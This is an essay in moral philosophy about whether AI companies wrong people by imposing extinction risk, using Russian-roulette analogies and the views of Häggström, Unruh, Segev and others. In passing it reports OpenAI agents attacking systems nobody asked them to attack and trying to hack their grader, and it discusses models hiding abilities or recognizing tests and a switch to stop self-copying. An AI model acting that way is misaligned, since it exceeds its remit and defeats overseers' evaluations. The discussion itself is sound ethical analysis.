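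Häggström concludes that the medical idea of consent does not suit projects on this scale, but he argues that AI companies still need collective consent that is democratically legitimate. He thinks they would need it even if nobody died, because their plans would disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society. Such consent would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it. In August 2025 he thought that neither the elections nor the consent existed.

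A person who loses a vote has not agreed to anything, so collective consent is only a substitute for individual consent. Still, societies use votes to settle speed limits and where to build power stations, and nobody has a better method. Voting suits extinction risk unusually well in one respect, because voters who accept the risk also bear it. With other dangers, a majority often votes to put the risk on somebody else, such as the people who live near a new power station.

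The greater difficulty is that most of the people at risk can't vote in American elections. The leading Western AI companies are American, and Americans are about 4% of the world's population. Even a perfectly informed American election would leave out the other 96%, as if the taxi driver had asked only the passenger in the front seat. Häggström calls for binding international agreements soon after American regulation, mainly to make the companies stop, but such agreements would also come closer to asking everyone at risk.

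Häggström cites polls suggesting that most people in the West want to slow the race towards superintelligence. Few respondents can have thought hard about what they would give up, so the polls are weak evidence about informed opinion. But they don't support the answer developers might give, that people would agree if they understood the benefits.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts part of the point. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that slower progress would leave more time for public debate, and that "society must have a say in how this technology is used". That is less than a say in whether companies build it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and points out that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow and is preparing to go public.

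### Who decides, who gains and who is at risk

Hundreds of millions of people choose to use AI products, but that may not mean they have accepted the risk. *Ethical risk for AI* (Douglas, Lacey and Howard, 2025) gives a reason to doubt it in a discussion of self-driving taxis. Passengers have chosen to ride, but pedestrians and other drivers have not, and they can't keep the taxis off their roads except by campaigning for a ban. With catastrophic AI, even customers are in the pedestrians' position, because they would still face the risk if they cancelled their subscriptions.

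Douglas and colleagues distinguish the people who decide on a risk, those who benefit from it and those exposed to it. Drawing on the philosopher Jonathan Wolff, they describe how these roles can fall to different parties:

| Relationship | Who decides | Who benefits | Who is exposed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paternalist | A | B | B | A developer's AI designs a surgical tool for a patient |
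| Guarantor | A | B | A | Microsoft promises to pay legal costs if users of its AI tools infringe copyright |
| Negative externality | A | A | B | The developer gains, but a flawed design endangers the worker who 3D-prints the tool |
| Adjudicatory | A | B | C | A regulator decides whether a company may expose the public to a risk |

They consider the negative externality especially worrying, because someone who gains from a risk without bearing it has too little reason to be careful.

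A risk of extinction does not fit any row exactly. The developers decide and benefit, but they would die with everyone else, as the taxi driver would die with his passengers. This gives them a strong motive for care that a factory owner who pollutes a distant river does not have. But it doesn't make their judgement a good guide for others. A founder who might become one of the richest people in history, or who hopes to be remembered for curing cancer, stands to gain more than most people from the same risk of death, so the gamble can look better to him than to them.

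The benefits might still reach everyone. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, greatly speed up economic growth and bring "a renaissance of democracy and freedom". If so, people at risk would share in the gains, though not equally. A 10% chance of death takes an expected seven years from a child with seventy years left to live. It takes only a few months from a sick man of 85, and a cure next year might give him far more than that. A subsistence farmer may wait a long time before she can afford the cure, but she bears the full risk from the start.

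Ordinary drivers endanger one another, and each benefits from being able to drive. The farmer imposes no comparable risk on the AI developers, so they can't justify the risk to her by appealing to a similar exchange. They would have to show that she gains enough from AI itself.

Douglas and colleagues draw on Maheshwari and Nyholm's account of domination, and argue that people who make decisions about a risk owe those who depend on them a duty to manage it. They think dependence need not become domination if the decision-maker fulfils that duty. This conclusion is too generous as it stands, because on the republican idea of freedom even a kind master dominates his slave. A developer would avoid dominating people only if its sense of duty came with rules it could not drop at will.

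### The developers' case

Amodei has given perhaps the fullest defence of building AI despite the danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risks of AI "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build ...", and that with the right choices "we can make them very small". He therefore rejects the way people used to picture AI, as "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster.

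This is a fair objection to treating any estimate as a fact of nature, but it doesn't reduce the developers' responsibility. Their choices affect the odds, just as Shooter affects them by deciding how many rounds to load.

His other main argument is that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments. Those benefits could be very large. Suppose advanced AI would prevent 20 million deaths a year, about a third of the world's total. Counting only people now alive, and counting every death equally, a year's delay would be worth it only if it lowered the risk of extinction by at least a quarter of a percentage point. Amodei believes that an extra year or two, well used, could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". If that means even one percentage point, his own argument supports slowing down, which he now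 recommends.

The argument about rivals is harder to answer. Amodei says that Anthropic set out to lower the overall risk "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist" by showing that safe practices are possible and pressing competitors to adopt them, a strategy he calls a "Race to the Top". If it works, the company has made each person's death less likely, and it is odd to accuse someone of imposing a risk on people she has made safer.

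Suppose two strangers are each about to play Russian roulette on Target, with two rounds in a six-chamber revolver. Target's chance of death is 56%. Shooter joins with one round in her own revolver, and her example persuades each stranger to remove one round. Target now faces three revolvers with one round each, and her chance of death falls to 42%. If Shooter could have persuaded the strangers without playing, she should have done so, and Target has a complaint against her. If joining was the only way to persuade them, it is much less clear that Target has a complaint.

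Amodei thinks joining was the only way, or at least by far the best, because the leading company has the most influence on the others. But he admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". If Shooter's arrival also leads each of the others to spin and fire twice, Target faces five shots instead of three, and her chance of death rises to 60%, higher than if Shooter had stayed away. Whether Anthropic has made people safer depends on which effect is stronger, and outsiders can hardly measure either effect.

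The history of these companies gives some reason for suspicion. As Häggström tells it, the founders of DeepMind wanted to create superintelligence for the benefit of humanity. Distrust of DeepMind then helped to motivate OpenAI, and distrust of OpenAI led to Anthropic and xAI. Each group may have sincerely believed that the world would be safer with it in the race, and the race now has four more companies than it might have had. Häggström lists this belief among the likely causes of the companies' behaviour, along with commercial incentives, a "we can handle it" culture and the thought that someone else will build AI anyway. He adds that explaining the behaviour does not automatically excuse it.

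### Low risk from weak models

Developers can also say that they have not yet imposed a serious risk. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged that the company's models at the time posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic argued that the expected harm from known misalignment was low, and thought it very unlikely that it had missed severe and pervasive misalignment. It acknowledged that models might have hidden abilities, or recognize tests more often than the company believes.

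Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed these claims for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and only to a lesser extent because of safeguards or alignment training. They did not think Anthropic's evidence came close to ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they were not sure its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

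If the reviewers are right, the companies have a good answer to the charge that last summer's models were like a loaded revolver. But that answer gets weaker with every improvement in the models, and the companies are trying to make them more capable. Even if a model cannot kill anyone now, the people it might endanger later will want to know what the company plans to do as its models become more capable.

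AI is advancing quickly. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) describes METR's finding in November that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

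So the low risk of present models can justify using them, but not a plan to build much stronger ones. To justify that plan, a company needs a credible way to make the stronger models safe, or to stop if it can't. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. But Nathan Calvin, a critic, has pointed out that the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy drops the company's earlier commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally when it can't give enough assurance about the risks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. That may be true, but people whose safety depends on a promise have reason to object if whoever made it can withdraw it.

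### Due care

A careful driver who kills a child has a much better defence than a drunk one. But care helps to justify a risk only if the risk that remains after the precautions is acceptable. Even if Shooter had cleaned the revolver, checked twice that it held only one round and called an ambulance in advance, she still ought not to have pulled the trigger.

The companies do take precautions. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing some training to improve safety after a series of incidents. In the worst one, by Amodei's account, a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. Anthropic has since begun giving outside evaluators access similar to that of its employees, which burdens the company but gives outsiders some means of checking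 what it does.

Häggström thinks the usual safety tests fail for reasons that more effort would not fix. No finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will meet, and users kept finding new abilities in GPT-4 for months after its release. A clever enough model might also recognize a test and hide what it can do, so developers can trust the results only if they already know that the model is honest. Testing can also be dangerous in itself, because the first people a highly manipulative model could manipulate are the staff who test it.

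Cotra's view is milder but supports the same conclusion. No settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. When a model does well on a safety benchmark, it is hard to tell whether training merely taught it to do well on benchmarks. If nobody knows how to measure a danger, a company can follow the best existing practice and still not know how much risk it is imposing. Due care would then usually mean going more slowly.

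Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety, because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. If he is right, a company cannot show due care by showing that it is more careful than its rivals, since even the most careful company may not be careful enough.

Companies can also fail by simpler standards. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August that its bioweapon filters had been off for eleven months on contractors' exchanges with its models. Preventing such a lapse requires no new science. Its seriousness does not depend on whether anyone exploited it, because the filters exist to guard against misuse that nobody can rule out.

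### Believing that the danger is high

Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them investigated, and Häggström notes that their report, dated 1946, found this very unlikely but still called further work "highly desirable". We now know that ignition was impossible, so the objective risk was zero, but the people who went ahead did not know that. If one of them had believed there was a 10% chance of killing everyone and had still gone ahead to keep to the schedule, he would have done something monstrous, judged by his own beliefs, even though nobody was in danger.

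The same could be true of AI. Häggström reports that Amodei put the risk at 10% to 25% in 2023, and that Altman has described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". Advanced AI may turn out to be easy to control, for reasons nobody has discovered yet. That would not justify developers who thought they were taking a large risk with other people's lives and had no adequate reason to take it. On a belief-relative version of the completed-wrong view, they would have wronged those people. On the harm-based view, they would be culpable but lucky that no harm resulted.

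If belief were all that mattered, though, a developer could avoid doing wrong by refusing to think about the danger. Suppose two companies train the same kind of model with the same safeguards. One company's directors have studied the evidence and believe the risk is 10%, while the other's have read nothing and believe it is zero. It would be perverse to condemn only the first. An evidence-relative standard treats the two decisions alike, because the same evidence was available to both companies. The worried directors may deserve more blame for going ahead, since they knew what they were doing, but the others deserve blame for not finding out.

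Whether people who give high estimates of extinction risk are acting wrongly by their own standards depends on what they believe about the difference their own work makes, not on the estimate alone. A researcher may think that the chance of extinction is 10% and that it would be 11% if she resigned. She then believes that going to work makes everyone safer. She should be wary of that belief, because it also lets her keep a well-paid and interesting job.

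Companies face the same test. Amodei has written that building AI "too fast is reckless", and that its makers must slow the pace at which they improve it. Since Anthropic, his company, has been speeding up, he needs to believe that slowing down before others do would do little good or would make things worse, for example by giving the lead to someone less careful. He may well believe it. But if he came to think that Anthropic could make people safer by slowing down first, and it kept its pace to protect its lead, it would be reckless by his own standard.

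## Which wrong a bystander averts by reducing AI risk

Suppose a company is about to release an AI system that has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and neither the system's benefits nor the company's precautions justify the risk. A donor with no ties to the company could fund a campaign to stop the release, research to make the system safer first, a team to contain or repair it once it is running, or shelters where some people could survive a catastrophe. All four could save lives. Whether they would also avert a wrong depends mostly on timing, because on the completed-wrong view the company wrongs people when it imposes the risk, and on the harm-based view it wrongs them only if the harm occurs.

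### Four ways to intervene

The table applies both views to a world of 8 billion people. It assumes that the research would cut the risk from 10% to 9%, the containment team would cut it from 10% to 5%, and the shelters would save 8 million people in a catastrophe. These figures are illustrative, and the verdicts are inferences from the two views, not claims their defenders have made about AI.

| What the donor funds | What it averts on the completed-wrong view | What it averts on the harm-based view |
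|---|---|---|
| Stopping the system before anyone builds or releases it | 8 billion impositions of risk | 800 million expected wrongful deaths |
| Making it safer before release | No impositions, but each wrong becomes less grave; all 8 billion wrongs if the risk falls to a permissible level | 80 million expected wrongful deaths |
| Containing or correcting it after release | Not the original impositions, though perhaps further ones | 400 million expected wrongful deaths |
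| Building shelters | No impositions, though shelters built before release may make some of the wrongs less grave | 800,000 expected wrongful deaths |

The right-hand column multiplies the chance of the deaths by their number. Stopping the release removes a 10% chance of 8 billion deaths, which is 800 million deaths in expectation. The release would have killed either everyone or nobody, so on the harm-based view there is a 90% chance that the donor prevents no wrong. On the completed-wrong view, she is certain to prevent 8 billion wrongs. *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* counts in the same way when it applies McCarthy's view to the river case, with one infringement for each person downstream.

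The middle column depends on when the company imposes the risk, which may be before the release. Rowe asks when the risk from Beth's lottery machine could start to harm Adam, which is a different question from when Beth wrongs him. She seems to wrong him when she switches the machine on, rather than when she sets it up. Releasing an AI system may resemble switching on the machine, but building the system can already impose part of the risk, because it might escape during testing or thieves might copy it. In that case, a donor who stops only the release is too late to avert that part.

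Stopping one company also achieves less if another would release the same kind of system. Bowen (2022), in *Robust Rights and Harmless Wronging*, imagines a hitman whose admirer secretly follows her on every job, ready to shoot if she fails. Her shot leaves the victim no worse off, since the admirer would have killed him at the same instant. Bowen thinks she still violates his right, because it could easily have happened that neither of them shot. By the same reasoning, a company can wrong people even if a rival would have imposed the same risk on them. But if the donor stops the company and the rival goes ahead, the same 8 billion people face the same risk from a different wrongdoer. If there is an 80% chance that the rival goes ahead, stopping the company averts 160 million expected deaths instead of 800 million.

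Shelters are harder to classify. In *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, Unruh (2020) describes a cup of coffee that someone has already poisoned, giving it a 50% chance of damaging the drinker's heart. A second person adds more of the poison, which raises the chance to 70%, and then an antidote that brings it back to 50%. If the antidote neutralizes the extra poison, Unruh thinks the moral constraint against doing harm doesn't count against what the second person did. If the poison still attacks the heart and the antidote protects it in some other way, she is less sure, because this looks more like compensating the drinker for a harm than not harming him.

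In Unruh's example, one person adds both substances, but the distinction also applies to a donor. Repairing a system before release is like neutralizing the poison. A shelter is like an antidote that works without neutralizing the poison, because it protects some people but leaves the system as dangerous as before. So even shelters that are finished before the release and greatly improve some people's chances may not make the company's wrong much less grave. On the harm-based view, the shelters would avert the wrongful deaths of the people inside, but the company would still have wronged those people by causing them to lose their homes and most of the people they knew.

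### From 10% to 9%

Cutting the risk from 10% to 9% saves 80 million lives in expectation. But on the completed-wrong view, a company that exposes 8 billion people to a 9% chance of death without justification still wrongs all of them, so the cut achieves nothing if the donor only counts how many people the company wrongs.

This is a good reason not to rely on counting. Unruh makes a related point against theories on which a risk matters morally only above some threshold. In her example, a driver speeds up while approaching a pedestrian who is already at risk because the road is slippery. If the pedestrian's risk was already above the threshold, these theories can't explain what is wrong with raising it. On these theories, there would also be nothing good about lowering a risk that remains above the threshold, as the donor's research does.

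On Unruh's alternative, the strength of the reason against an act depends on how likely the act is to do harm. She leaves the exact relation open. The strength might be proportional to the expected harm, or it might rise in steps, with one level for likely harms and another for very likely ones. Bowen also allows that, of his two victims of the same electric shock, the one at greater risk may have the graver complaint.

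If the gravity of each wrong is proportional to the risk, cutting the risk from 10% to 9% makes each of the 8 billion wrongs a tenth less grave, so it does a tenth as much good as stopping the release. The harm-based view gives the same ratio, since 80 million is a tenth of 800 million. Two donors could therefore disagree about whom the company wrongs and still rank these projects in the same order. But if the gravity rises in steps, 10% and 9% may well be on the same step, and then the cut would not make the wrongs any less grave.

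Part of the wrong might also not depend on the size of the risk. On the domination account, for example, a company that risks everyone's lives without asking them has them at its mercy whether the chance of death is 10% or 9%. If half of the wrong were fixed in this way, cutting the risk from 10% to 9% would make the wrong only a twentieth less serious. The completed-wrong view would then favour stopping the release somewhat more strongly than the harm-based view does.

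Reducing a risk to a permissible level does prevent the wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that a one-in-a-million risk of extinction is permissible and that anything higher is not. A donor can pay for research that cuts one system's risk from 10% to 9%, or for research that cuts another system's risk from two in a million to one in a million. The first project saves 80 million lives in expectation but leaves 8 billion people wronged. The second saves only 8,000 in expectation, but the company that releases the system then wrongs nobody. A donor who aimed to minimize the number of people wronged would choose the second project. It is hard to believe that this is right, since the first would save ten thousand times as many lives. Anyone who holds the completed-wrong view should therefore say that imposing a risk just above the permissible level is only a very slight wrong.

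A permissible level of risk can matter on the harm-based view too. A one-in-a-million risk still means 8,000 expected deaths. On Thomson's strict version of the right not to be harmed, the victims would be wronged, just as the man with the light switch wronged his neighbour. On Slavny's condition they would not be, because the harm must come about through a wrongful act and the release was permissible. So someone who accepts Slavny's condition could say that research that lowered the risk from 10% to one in a million had averted all 800 million expected wrongful deaths, although 8,000 expected deaths remained.

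Making a system safer can also increase the overall risk. Suppose the company's directors are undecided, with a 50% chance of releasing the system at a 10% risk of extinction. The donor's research lowers that risk to 9%, which reassures them and raises the chance of release to 60%. The overall risk of extinction then rises from 5% to 5.4%, which adds 32 million expected deaths. The chance that the company wrongs everyone by releasing the system also rises. On either view, then, the donor needs to know how her research will affect the decision to release it.

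### After the release

Once the company has released the system, nobody can change the fact that it did. Unruh quotes the philosophers David McNaughton and Piers Rawling on people who put others in danger and then try to remove the danger. They suggest that the wrong is in starting a chain of events with the intention of placing someone under threat, and that it "cannot be undone by later interference". Applying their remark to a bystander who reduces AI risk extends it, since an AI company does not intend any threat and they are discussing people who interfere with their own threats, but the extension seems fair. Shooter has still shot at Target even if the third housemate saves her life by shoving her bed out of the line of fire just in time.

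Even a quick repair by the company itself may come too late to avert the wrong. In another of Unruh's examples, Anna's factory releases extra toxic waste into a river, and she installs equipment that filters out the same amount. Unruh thinks the constraint against doing harm gives Anna no reason to refrain from releasing the waste, because the people who live by the river are never at greater risk. But Unruh stipulates that there is no delay. If the filters started a month late, the residents would be at greater risk for that month, and cleaning the river afterwards would not change that. Likewise, a company that releases a dangerous system and repairs it a month later has imposed the risk for a month.

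The company also cannot cancel the wrong by doing good elsewhere. Unruh imagines Clara, who drives drunk and whose phone offsets the risk by, for example, giving more of her money to charity. The people who benefit are not the pedestrians she endangers, so she still has the same reason not to drive drunk. Similarly, a company that endangered everyone could not make up for it by paying for malaria nets, though paying for them would still be good.

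A rescue that people can rely on in advance reduces the risk imposed. A man who lights a bonfire beside a staffed fire station puts his neighbour's shed at less risk than he would if the nearest crew were an hour away. Likewise, the company would impose a smaller risk if a competent containment team were standing by on the day of the release and the evidence showed that it would probably succeed. The donor can therefore reduce the wrong if she pays for the team in time for the release, but only the harm if she pays afterwards.

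The donor might also avert a further wrong. Unruh argues that people have special obligations to those they have wronged, and that someone who can save either their own victims or strangers ought to save their own victims. If so, a company that has wrongly released a dangerous system owes it to the people at risk to recall it if it still can, and would wrong them again by leaving it running. A campaign that forces a recall would therefore prevent this second wrong and some of the expected deaths, although it can't undo the first wrong.

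### Taking the bullet out

Suppose the third housemate finds the revolver on the kitchen table, secretly takes out the only round and puts the gun back. That night Shooter, who suspects nothing, points it at Target and pulls the trigger. Target is in no danger. On the harm-based view, the housemate has removed any chance that Shooter will wrong Target. On the completed-wrong view, whether Shooter still wrongs Target depends on which sense of risk matters.

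If objective risk matters, the housemate has averted the wrong, because the chance of a shot was zero with no round in the gun. There was also no risk on Stefánsson's definition, since his ideal reasoner would know that the gun was empty.

If belief-relative risk matters, the housemate has not averted the wrong. Shooter believed she was taking a one-in-six chance of killing Target, so on this view she wronged Target just as much as if the round had been in the gun.

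Evidence-relative risk depends on what counts as available evidence. If it includes what Shooter would have seen by opening the empty cylinder, the risk was zero, but if it includes only the information she already had, the risk was one in six. The housemate could remove this ambiguity by replacing the round with a dud that looks real, since the risk would then be one in six on any evidence Shooter could reasonably have gathered.

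Rowe describes a very similar case in which no bystander intervenes and Beth loads a blank by mistake. Rowe thinks Beth wrongs Adam by firing what she believes is a loaded revolver at him, whether or not there is an objective chance of hitting him. If he is right, a housemate who replaces the round saves Target from a one-in-six chance of death without preventing Shooter from wronging her.

This is plausible as a judgement about Shooter, who still owes Target an apology, but it has an odd consequence as advice to a bystander. If only Shooter's beliefs matter, the housemate could avert the wrong without removing the round, by persuading Shooter that the gun was empty. Shooter would then wrong nobody by firing it, even though Target would face the same one-in-six chance of death. Similarly, a lobbyist who convinced a company that its dangerous system was safe would avert 8 billion wrongs without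 making anyone safer. Bowen raises a related objection that evidence-relative theories of rights imply that people's rights change whenever others get new evidence, whereas it seems more natural to think that the others are finding out what those rights are.

On Bowen's proposal, rights protect people from losses that could easily have happened, so whether Shooter violated Target's right seems to depend on how the housemate came to unload the gun. If he noticed it only because he had gone to the kitchen for water, the gun could easily have stayed loaded, and Shooter probably did violate Target's right. If he checks the house every evening and unloads any gun he finds, Target could not easily have died, and Shooter did not violate a right of this kind.

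In the parallel AI case, an engineer at the data centre has secretly installed a switch that will cut the power if the system tries to copy itself elsewhere. The company releases the system, believing it has a 10% chance of killing everyone. If the switch is certain to work, the objective risk is zero, and the engineer has averted both the harm and, on an objective version of the completed-wrong view, the wrong. On a belief-relative version, the company has wronged 8 billion people who were never in danger. On Bowen's proposal, it matters whether the engineer could easily have failed to install the switch, for example because a manager nearly cancelled the work.

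The engineer might do better to tell the company about the switch. The company would then know that the risk was zero and could release the system without wronging anyone in any of these senses. But it might also drop its other precautions because of the switch, or build something that the switch could not stop. If so, secrecy would be safer, and the engineer would be right to choose it even though the company's wrong would remain, because a wrong that puts nobody in objective danger matters much less than a catastrophe.

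### One wrong or two

If the gun is loaded and kills Target, then on the harm-based view Shooter has wronged her once, by killing her. On the completed-wrong view, Shooter had already wronged her by playing, and the killing might be a second wrong or might make the first wrong far graver.

The answer probably depends on why risking is wrong. If playing was wrong only because it could kill Target, as the derived accounts hold, then counting both the risk and the death in full seems to count the same thing twice. Criminal courts do not usually punish a murderer separately for attempting the same murder. If playing was also wrong for an independent reason, such as the power Shooter took over Target's life, that reason still applies when Target dies. A full list of the wrongs Shooter did to her would then include both risking her life and killing her.

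Bowen's remark about the electric shocks makes the single-wrong answer a little harder to accept. If two people receive the same shock, and the one who faced the greater risk has the more serious complaint, then the risk must still matter after the harm has occurred. But there could still be only one wrong, whose seriousness depends on both the risk and the result, as the seriousness of a theft might depend on both the amount stolen and how the thief stole it.

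Whether endangering and killing a person in one act is one wrong or two determines whether the donor may add the table's two columns together. If it is two, the company that releases the system commits 8 billion wrongs of endangerment for certain and an expected 800 million wrongful killings, for an expected total of 8.8 billion wrongs. If it is one, the expected total is 8 billion, because the company is expected to endanger 7.2 billion people without killing them and to kill 800 million.

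A containment team that removed all of the remaining risk right after the release would avert the 800 million expected killings. If endangering someone and then killing them are two wrongs, this reduces the expected total from 8.8 billion to 8 billion. If they are one wrong, the total stays at 8 billion, because the company still endangered everyone the team saves, but the worst of those wrongs become much less grave. The team has done the same thing in both cases, which suggests that the method of counting matters little. A donor who gives killing far more weight than endangering will make nearly the same decision under either method.

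### One imposition or many

If Shooter came back every night and spun the cylinder again, she would wrong Target every night. If she set a trap on the stairs and forgot about it, she would have acted only once, although the danger would last as long as the trap did. An AI system in use could resemble either case. Which one it resembles matters to the donor because she can still avert impositions that have not happened yet.

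Running a system on the company's own computers is more like the nightly roulette. The company pays for the electricity, employs the staff and could switch the system off at any time, so it seems to go on imposing the risk for as long as it keeps the system running. Publishing the model for anyone to download and run is more like setting the trap, because the company has nothing further to do and usually can't reverse the release.

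Philosophers have not agreed on a rule for dividing conduct into separate acts, and Unruh leaves the question open in her discussion of offsetting. The donor should not let her decision depend on the answer, because it changes the number of impositions she averts without changing the danger. Suppose the 10% risk is spread evenly over ten years, at about 1.05% a year, and after three safe years the donor could get the system switched off. The remaining risk is 7.1%, so switching it off averts about 570 million expected deaths. If releasing the system was a single imposition, she averts no impositions, since it took place three years ago. If each year is a new imposition on each person, she averts 56 billion, and if each month is, 672 billion.

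A better measure is how much unjustified risk the company has yet to impose. This comes to 7.1% for each person, whether one divides it into years, months or days. On this measure, the company also can't defend each day's conduct by pointing out that an average day's risk is only about one in 35,000.

Some changes do look like new impositions however one divides up the time. If the company gives the system control of a power grid, or replaces it with a more capable version, it exposes people to a danger they did not face before. A donor who prevents the change averts that imposition entirely, as she would by stopping a new release.

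People who download a published model can impose risks of their own. Someone who runs a copy, knowing that it might escape their control, endangers others by their own choice. Persuading them to delete it prevents them from wronging people further, even though it is years too late to stop the company from publishing the model.

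## Whether there is reason to prevent a wrong beyond preventing its harm

A duty not to wrong people is a duty about one's own conduct, and it takes a further argument to show that it gives anyone else a reason to prevent a breach. Suppose a man has promised to ring his sister on her birthday. If he doesn't ring, he breaks a duty to her. A colleague who knows about the promise has no such duty, and it isn't obvious that she has any reason to urge him to call, except that his sister would enjoy it.

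Even if an AI company wrongs eight billion people by releasing a dangerous system, it doesn't follow that a donor has a reason to stop the wrong beyond her reason to save lives. Philosophers have mostly discussed this further reason through cases in which a wrong act does more good than harm. Someone who prevents the wrong in those cases makes the outcome worse, so she can't be acting out of concern for outcomes.

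### A sleeping draught for the surgeon

A surgeon is about to kill a patient and give his organs to five others, who will otherwise die. Or a man on a bridge is about to push someone in front of a runaway trolley, killing that person but saving five others further along the track. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, may approve, but nearly everyone else thinks both acts are wrong. Segev, in *Should We Prevent Deontological Wrongdoing?*, adds a bystander who can offer the surgeon or the pusher a drink that will make him fall asleep and forget his plan. It seems she should offer it, although five people will then die instead of one.

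Segev's puzzle is that the usual explanations of why the killing is wrong don't support this. One is that doing harm is worse than allowing it, but a bystander who keeps the drink to herself only allows harm.

Another is that it is wrong to intend harm, even as a means to something good. Most philosophers who accept this apply it only to people who do harm intentionally, which again leaves out the bystander. If they extended it to people who allow harm intentionally, the verdict would depend on her motives in an odd way. She would act wrongly if she let the surgeon carry on so that the five would live, but not if she let him carry on out of laziness.

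A third explanation is that the surgeon wrongs his patient by using the patient's body without consent. This applies to the bystander only if failing to rescue someone can count as using him. If it can, it would also be wrong to leave a man lying on the track so that his body will stop the trolley, and Segev doubts that this is wrong.

These theories may even imply that she should not offer the drink. Most of them favour bringing about the best outcome when a person can do so without violating a constraint or making a sacrifice, and she can do so by not intervening.

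No such puzzle arises when a wrong act makes things worse. If a mugger is about to stab someone for his phone, the injury is a reason for the mugger not to do it and for anyone else to stop him. The same is normally true of releasing an AI system with a 10% chance of killing everyone, because 800 million expected deaths are a reason for anybody to prevent the release. The dispute is about whether the donor has any further reason to prevent it.

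### Less than a finger, more than four lives

The intuition that people should prevent wrongs is weaker in other cases. In one example from Segev, a woman turns a trolley away from five people onto a side track, where it will kill one man. She doesn't care about the five and turns the trolley only because she wants the man dead. Many people think it is permissible to turn a trolley to save five people at the expense of one, but some philosophers think her motive makes the act wrong. Even so, few would want a bystander to stop her and let the five die. According to Segev, Victor Tadros thinks there is a reason to have someone with a better motive turn the trolley in her place, but only a weak one.

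Harmless lies and harmless broken promises are closer to pure risk. Even if they are wrong, Segev doubts that anyone has a reason to prevent them. He tests this with a case in which stopping a harmless lie means letting someone get hurt. That would be unreasonable, even if the injury was not very serious.

Segev also compares wrongs with accidents. Suppose a bystander can prevent either an attack or an accident, and the victim of either would lose an arm. People disagree about whether she should stop the attack, and those who think she should may be influenced by side effects, such as the fear that crime causes. But if the victim of the accident would lose an arm and a finger, Segev thinks the bystander should prevent the accident.

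These judgements are hard to reconcile. If the bystander should stop the surgeon because wrongs carry extra weight, then preventing one wrongful killing must matter more than the four additional lives she gives up. But if she should prevent the slightly worse accident rather than the wrongful maiming, the extra weight of a wrongful maiming must be less than the value of a finger. Murder is worse than maiming, but not by enough to explain such a large gap. Something other than a general reason to prevent wrongs probably explains why she should stop the surgeon.

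### For the victim's sake, or the wrongdoer's

The most direct solution Segev considers is that everyone should minimize violations of moral constraints, no matter who commits them. This gives the bystander a reason to stop the surgeon, but few people who believe in constraints accept it. Minimizing murders would require a person to kill one innocent to prevent two murders, and they usually think this is wrong.

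A second solution appeals to the victim's rights. If the patient has a right that the surgeon not kill him, perhaps he also has a right that others protect him. Segev replies that this mostly restates the puzzle. The patient may fight back because morality doesn't require him to give up his life for five strangers, but the bystander's life is not at stake, so she can't justify preferring him to the five in the same way.

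The remaining solution is that we have reason to prevent a wrong for the wrongdoer's sake. Brownlee (2019), in *Acting Defensively for the Sake of Our Attacker*, argues that a third party who can defend a victim without undue burden may do so for the attacker's sake too, and sometimes must. The defence saves the attacker from committing a "morally defiling act".

Segev doubts that there is reason to prevent a wrong beyond preventing its harm. People think they should stop the surgeon even if someone is forcing him to operate and he is hardly to blame. And locking a door to protect a victim does not improve the would-be murderer's moral record. Persuading him not to kill would improve it, which may be why persuasion seems more appealing than force, though helping people understand morality could be valuable anyway.

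These objections show that concern for wrongdoers can't be the whole explanation, but it may still be part of it. A woman whose brother is about to do something terrible surely has a reason to stop him for his own sake, and Segev allows that parents and friends may be special cases. An AI developer's colleagues might have a similar reason to talk him out of a reckless release, though a donor who has never met him would have a much weaker one.

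### Mogensen's argument for staying out

Mogensen (2015), in *Should We Prevent Optimific Wrongs?*, accepts what Segev finds unsettling. An optimific wrong is a wrong act whose outcome is at least as good as that of any alternative. In Mogensen's main case, a stranger is about to push a hiker off a bridge to stop a trolley from killing five people. In a large web survey he cites, only 11% of participants thought that pushing someone in this kind of case was permissible. He feels the pull of the idea that a bystander ought to intervene, but argues against it roughly as follows:

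1. Allowing harm is easier to justify than doing harm.
2. If the hiker were already lying on the track, and his body would stop the trolley, a passer-by could therefore leave him there to save the five.
3. A passer-by who lets the stranger push the hiker allows the same death, and the same five people survive.
4. Letting the stranger push him could be harder to justify only if, for any wrong act, there were some reason to prevent it beyond the reasons to prevent harm to its victims.
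5. There is no such reason, so the passer-by may let it happen.

Mogensen recognizes that the first step doesn't establish the second by itself. Someone can think that allowing a death is less bad than causing one and still think that allowing it is wrong here. The second step therefore needs its own defence.

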